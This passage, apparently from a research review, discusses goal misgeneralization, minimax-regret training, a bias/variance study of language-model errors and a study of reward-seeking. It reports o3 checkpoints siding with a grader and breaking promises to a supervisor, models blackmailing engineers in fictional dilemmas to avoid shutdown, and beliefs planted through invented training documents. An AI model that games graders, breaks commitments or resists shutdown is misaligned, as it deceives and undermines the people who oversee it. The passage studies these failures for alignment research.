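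Capability failures became more frequent, though. One reader guessed that these agents had learned that going right was not enough but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything more complicated. If so, the fall in objective failures overstates the improvement, because some of them have become capability failures.

Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could appear instead of how often it moved. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found coins throughout the level. In the grid world with monsters, lengthening the training episodes from 25 to 100 steps was enough to prevent the failure, because the agent then experienced periods without monsters.

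These results show that agents of this kind can learn to pursue the coin, but not that the original agent already had that ability and was using it for something else. Koch and Langosco concede that it never learned the skill, and that the agents that did were trained on varied levels from the start. Testing whether CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' definition would require briefly training the finished agent on levels with a moved coin and comparing it with an agent trained from scratch. Until then, CoinRun is an objective robustness failure under the 2021 definition and undecided under Shah and colleagues' stricter one.

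Varied training also requires designers to foresee which coincidences matter. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, and one of their examples shows an agent creating a new situation through its own success. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops, and trees grow back faster when more are standing. While the agent was too unskilled to overchop, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could die out completely, it never recovered.

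Another option is to keep several models that all fit the training data and ask a human whenever the models disagree. For example, one maze agent might head for the cheese and another for the corner, and they would disagree once the cheese was moved out of the corner. As Shah and colleagues note, a system that acts only when every model agrees may be too cautious to be useful.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* changes what training optimizes. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward over levels. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes and is worth 1 point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, so a training run that ends within 0.02 of the best possible average may well produce such an agent. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the agent gets, and minimax-regret training tries to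 minimize the largest regret in any level. The corner agent has a regret of 1 in any maze where the cheese is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are. To come within 0.02 of the lowest possible maximum regret, an agent would have to reach the cheese almost without fail in every maze.

The paper proves more generally that approximately maximizing average reward can leave an agent with the wrong objective, but approximately minimizing the largest regret cannot. The guarantee covers only levels the training process can generate, so it does not help with a coincidence that holds in all of them. In practice, nobody can compute regret exactly, so the available methods look for levels where estimated regret is high. In the paper's grid worlds, these methods were more robust than sampling levels at random, but they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

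### What remains after a second stage of training

Many AI systems go through several stages of training with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what happens to an agent's earlier objective when a second stage rewards something else. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve of the agents had only one stage of training, and the other 96 had a second stage with a red or black object as the goal. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that the agent had never seen.

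The agents could have behaved erratically, since their training had never asked them to choose between such objects. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This forces the choices to be consistent, so an agent that usually prefers A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Excluding near ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure is an average over a larger set of about 300 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

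Such consistency supports describing the agents as having a behavioral objective, because a short list of scores predicts choices that were not used to fit them. That objective can still differ from the intended one. Features from the first stage kept some of their value after the second, even when the second goal lacked them.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 1, all values start at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross 0.5 each. If the second goal is a red plus, it is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only 0.25 each to red and plus, leaving red at 0.75, cross at 0.5 and plus at 0.25. Choosing between a cross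 and a plus in some new color, this agent would favor the cross, although its latest training rewarded a plus.

The full model accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting another. The researchers measured its error by how far its predicted choices diverged from the real ones, with 0 as a perfect score. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last stage of training had a higher error of 0.204. A version that used both stages but did not use their order had an error of 0.153, so the order made little difference overall, although it could change an individual agent's preferences considerably.

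Shape usually mattered more than color in these mazes, the reverse of Maze II. Brown and Young attribute this to a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. But Koch and colleagues also used convolutional networks, so that tendency can't explain the reversal.

The particular colors and shapes probably matter more. In the fitted model, feature strength was 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a plus or a ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Accordingly, an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red. Black scored 1.6, probably because the walls were also black. In Maze II, yellow may have been easier to pick out than a line. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, so a network could have found the training object by its green component, which a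 red line lacks. Neither paper reports a test of this explanation.

Brown and Young used one algorithm and one kind of maze, and they trained each agent only once. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how much an agent's preferences would change if the same training started from different random values.

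## Do current language models fail competently or incoherently?

The commenter who expected capability failures to fade and alignment failures to get worse as models grow offered no data for either prediction, but researchers can test one consequence. If the commenter is right, the errors that larger models still make should look less like blunders and more like consistent pursuit of something their developers did not want.

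*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined the related question of whether language models repeat the same errors or make different ones each time. One of the researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal, which is the opposite of the commenter's view.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

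Hägele and colleagues generally put each question to a model at least 30 times. Bias measures how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average:

expected error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 when the model's average answer is correct and all of the error comes from variation around that average.

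For a question with four options, of which A is correct, we can write an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If we define the error as the sum of squared differences from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), every wrong choice has an error of 2.

| What the model picks | Expected error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
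| B, C or D at random | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Any of the four at random | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the second row picks each wrong option equally often, yet two thirds of its error counts as bias because its average answer is far from A. Bias therefore doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal. Even the model that always picks B may have no goal and may just misread the question in the same way each time. The second row could also describe a model that deliberately answers wrong. Random guessing would pick A a quarter of the time, so a model that never picks A probably knows which option to avoid.

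The model in the last row is usually right, and its mistakes all go in the same direction, but nine tenths of its error is variance. A model that deliberately gave one particular wrong answer in a tenth of its attempts would get the same score, so this measure can count rare but purposeful misbehavior as incoherence.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the decomposition based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They got qualitatively similar results with squared error.

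### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixed issues in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about AI risk, such as whether they would object to being disconnected.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues held difficulty fixed by splitting each model's answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. Errors in the longer half were substantially more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. The same pattern held for the number of actions on SWE-bench.

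This does not show that long reasoning causes incoherence. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Long answers may instead be a symptom of incoherence, because a model that is not making progress on a question keeps reasoning.

Model size had no consistent effect on how coherently models failed. Among the Qwen3 models Hägele and colleagues tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors on MMLU questions of every difficulty. The remaining errors became more coherent with size on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, because variance fell more slowly than bias there. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

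Their synthetic experiment comes closest to separating objective from capability. They trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. Some directions were 50 times steeper than others, which makes the descent harder. Each network learned from examples of a position and the correct next step, and then had to produce a whole path from its own predictions. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

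Here capability lagged behind the objective, contrary to the commenter's expectation. But every training example pointed towards the true minimum, and no other objective fitted the examples equally well. A comparable maze experiment would vary the cheese's position during training, so that training would not favour going to the corner.

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently. They expect something like "industrial accidents" more often than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

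### What the benchmarks leave out

This inference goes too far for objective robustness, because the benchmarks were not designed to distinguish a proxy from the base objective. They have fixed right answers, so a model whose objective is to be correct would choose the same option as one whose objective is to match the answer key.

The maze agent would look incoherent in such a test if every maze had the cheese in the corner. It would reach the cheese nearly every time, and its few errors would come from getting stuck in various places, so variance could make up most of the error. If the evaluator moved the cheese, the agent would keep walking to the empty corner, and almost all of its error would be bias, even though its objective had not changed.

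The questions about AI risk bear more directly on a model's goals. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample to a question about being disconnected, which is some evidence against a fixed attitude to shutdown. However, the open-ended version had no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers measured how much the text of the answers varied. A model can express the same preference in many different words.

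Hägele and colleagues address part of this problem themselves. They split bias into the model's average departure from the training objective and the training objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate where designers specify the objective badly, because they expect variance and the first part to go to zero as capability grows. But an objective robustness failure belongs to the first part. The commenter disputed whether that part vanishes, and tasks without a competing proxy can't settle the question.

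*The Hot Mess of AI* is good evidence that these models become less consistent in long tasks, which limits their capability, but it provides little evidence about whether they would keep the right objective under a distribution shift that tested it.

### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) creates the kind of conflict that the benchmarks lack. It studies reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model, an OpenAI o3 checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), returns an even number. Lack of skill can't explain this, since any language model can produce an odd number. The researchers chose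 this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

To measure the tendency, the researchers had to change what a model believed about its grader. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test.

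A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The measure is

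gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but the results were mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

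A test of honesty produced larger differences. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, and broke it 87% of the time when they said that the grader rewarded completion. It had already broken the promise at close to that 87% rate before the extra training, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion changed its behavior little, while those about a grader that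 rewards honesty made it keep the promise far more often.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four evaluations. The original model already favored the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this. Separately, a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

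These results show that the models had a wrong objective, but only some of them show that the models remained capable. In the tests of coding style, the researchers discarded any output without a valid solution, so the models they counted could still program. The honesty figures count broken promises rather than completed tasks, so they don't show whether the models could still do the tasks.

Whether reward-seeking is an objective robustness failure depends on which objective the model's behavior is compared with. A model that seeks its grader's approval still pursues the base objective, since the grader assigns the reward. Under Hubinger's definitions, this would be an outer alignment failure, because the reward differs from what people want. Højmark and colleagues instead compare the model to the CoinRun agent, treating the grader's approval as the proxy and the developers' intention as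 the objective, which makes reward-seeking an objective robustness failure. The two readings agree once the model works without a grader, because it has no approval to seek and nothing ties its behavior to the original reward.

The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This counts against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking, though one null result on a different model does not overturn the o3 finding.

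Newer models show signs of it too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and does so more as training proceeds. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell. This shows that information about the grader affects what the model does, but not that the model would side with the grader against its developers.

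### Why varied training may not help

Placing the coin randomly in a few CoinRun levels reduced objective failures because an agent that ran past the coin lost reward. A model that seeks reward itself would not lose reward in any level, because it works out what the grader rewards and does that wherever the coin is. Minimax-regret training doesn't penalize such a model either, since a model that earns the highest possible reward in every level has no regret.

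More varied training may even encourage the problem. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, if total computation is fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

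Suppose a developer can run a million training episodes. If the developer splits them evenly across ten environments, the model gets 100,000 attempts at each, which is plenty for learning a trick that works only there. With 100,000 environments, the model gets ten attempts at each and barely begins to learn such tricks. But the habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all of them, so every episode may strengthen it.

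A toy model in *Physics of RL* roughly quantifies this reasoning. In this model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. Each tenfold drop in its initial probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of trying to do what the user wants. Varied training puts narrow tricks at a disadvantage, but variety alone does not favor either of two general strategies that earn the same reward. Grading errors can favor reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker scores higher whenever the grader rewards something the developers did not intend. Varied training is therefore still useful against proxies like "go right", provided that developers also improve the grader. The framework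 and the toy model are about which objective training selects, and neither is evidence that a particular deployed model has kept its capabilities while pursuing the wrong objective.

### When alignment training carries over

Developers can also train models directly to behave well and test whether that behavior extends to unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

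The content of the training examples mattered a great deal. According to *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an article about the study, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%. Another dataset, in which the model advised users facing their own dilemmas, achieved as much with 3 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as examples closely resembling the test did with 85 million. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the model's score on that test but not in separate audits.

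Moving from advising a user to facing a dilemma oneself is a real change of situation, so this is evidence that a desired objective can carry over. The low blackmail rate doesn't show how well the model could have carried out the blackmail, so it doesn't measure capability. The rate could also be low because the model has become better at recognizing alignment tests, which would make it blackmail less in them regardless of how it behaved elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which alignment training carried over less well to new situations the more a model noticed its graders during training.

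How far such training carries over also depends on the training that came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then on examples of aligned conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values in new situations, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. The final examples did not determine the objective on their own, just as the small maze agents kept some of their first goal after a second stage of training. The earlier stage also substantially reduced misbehavior in tests like those that had produced the blackmail.
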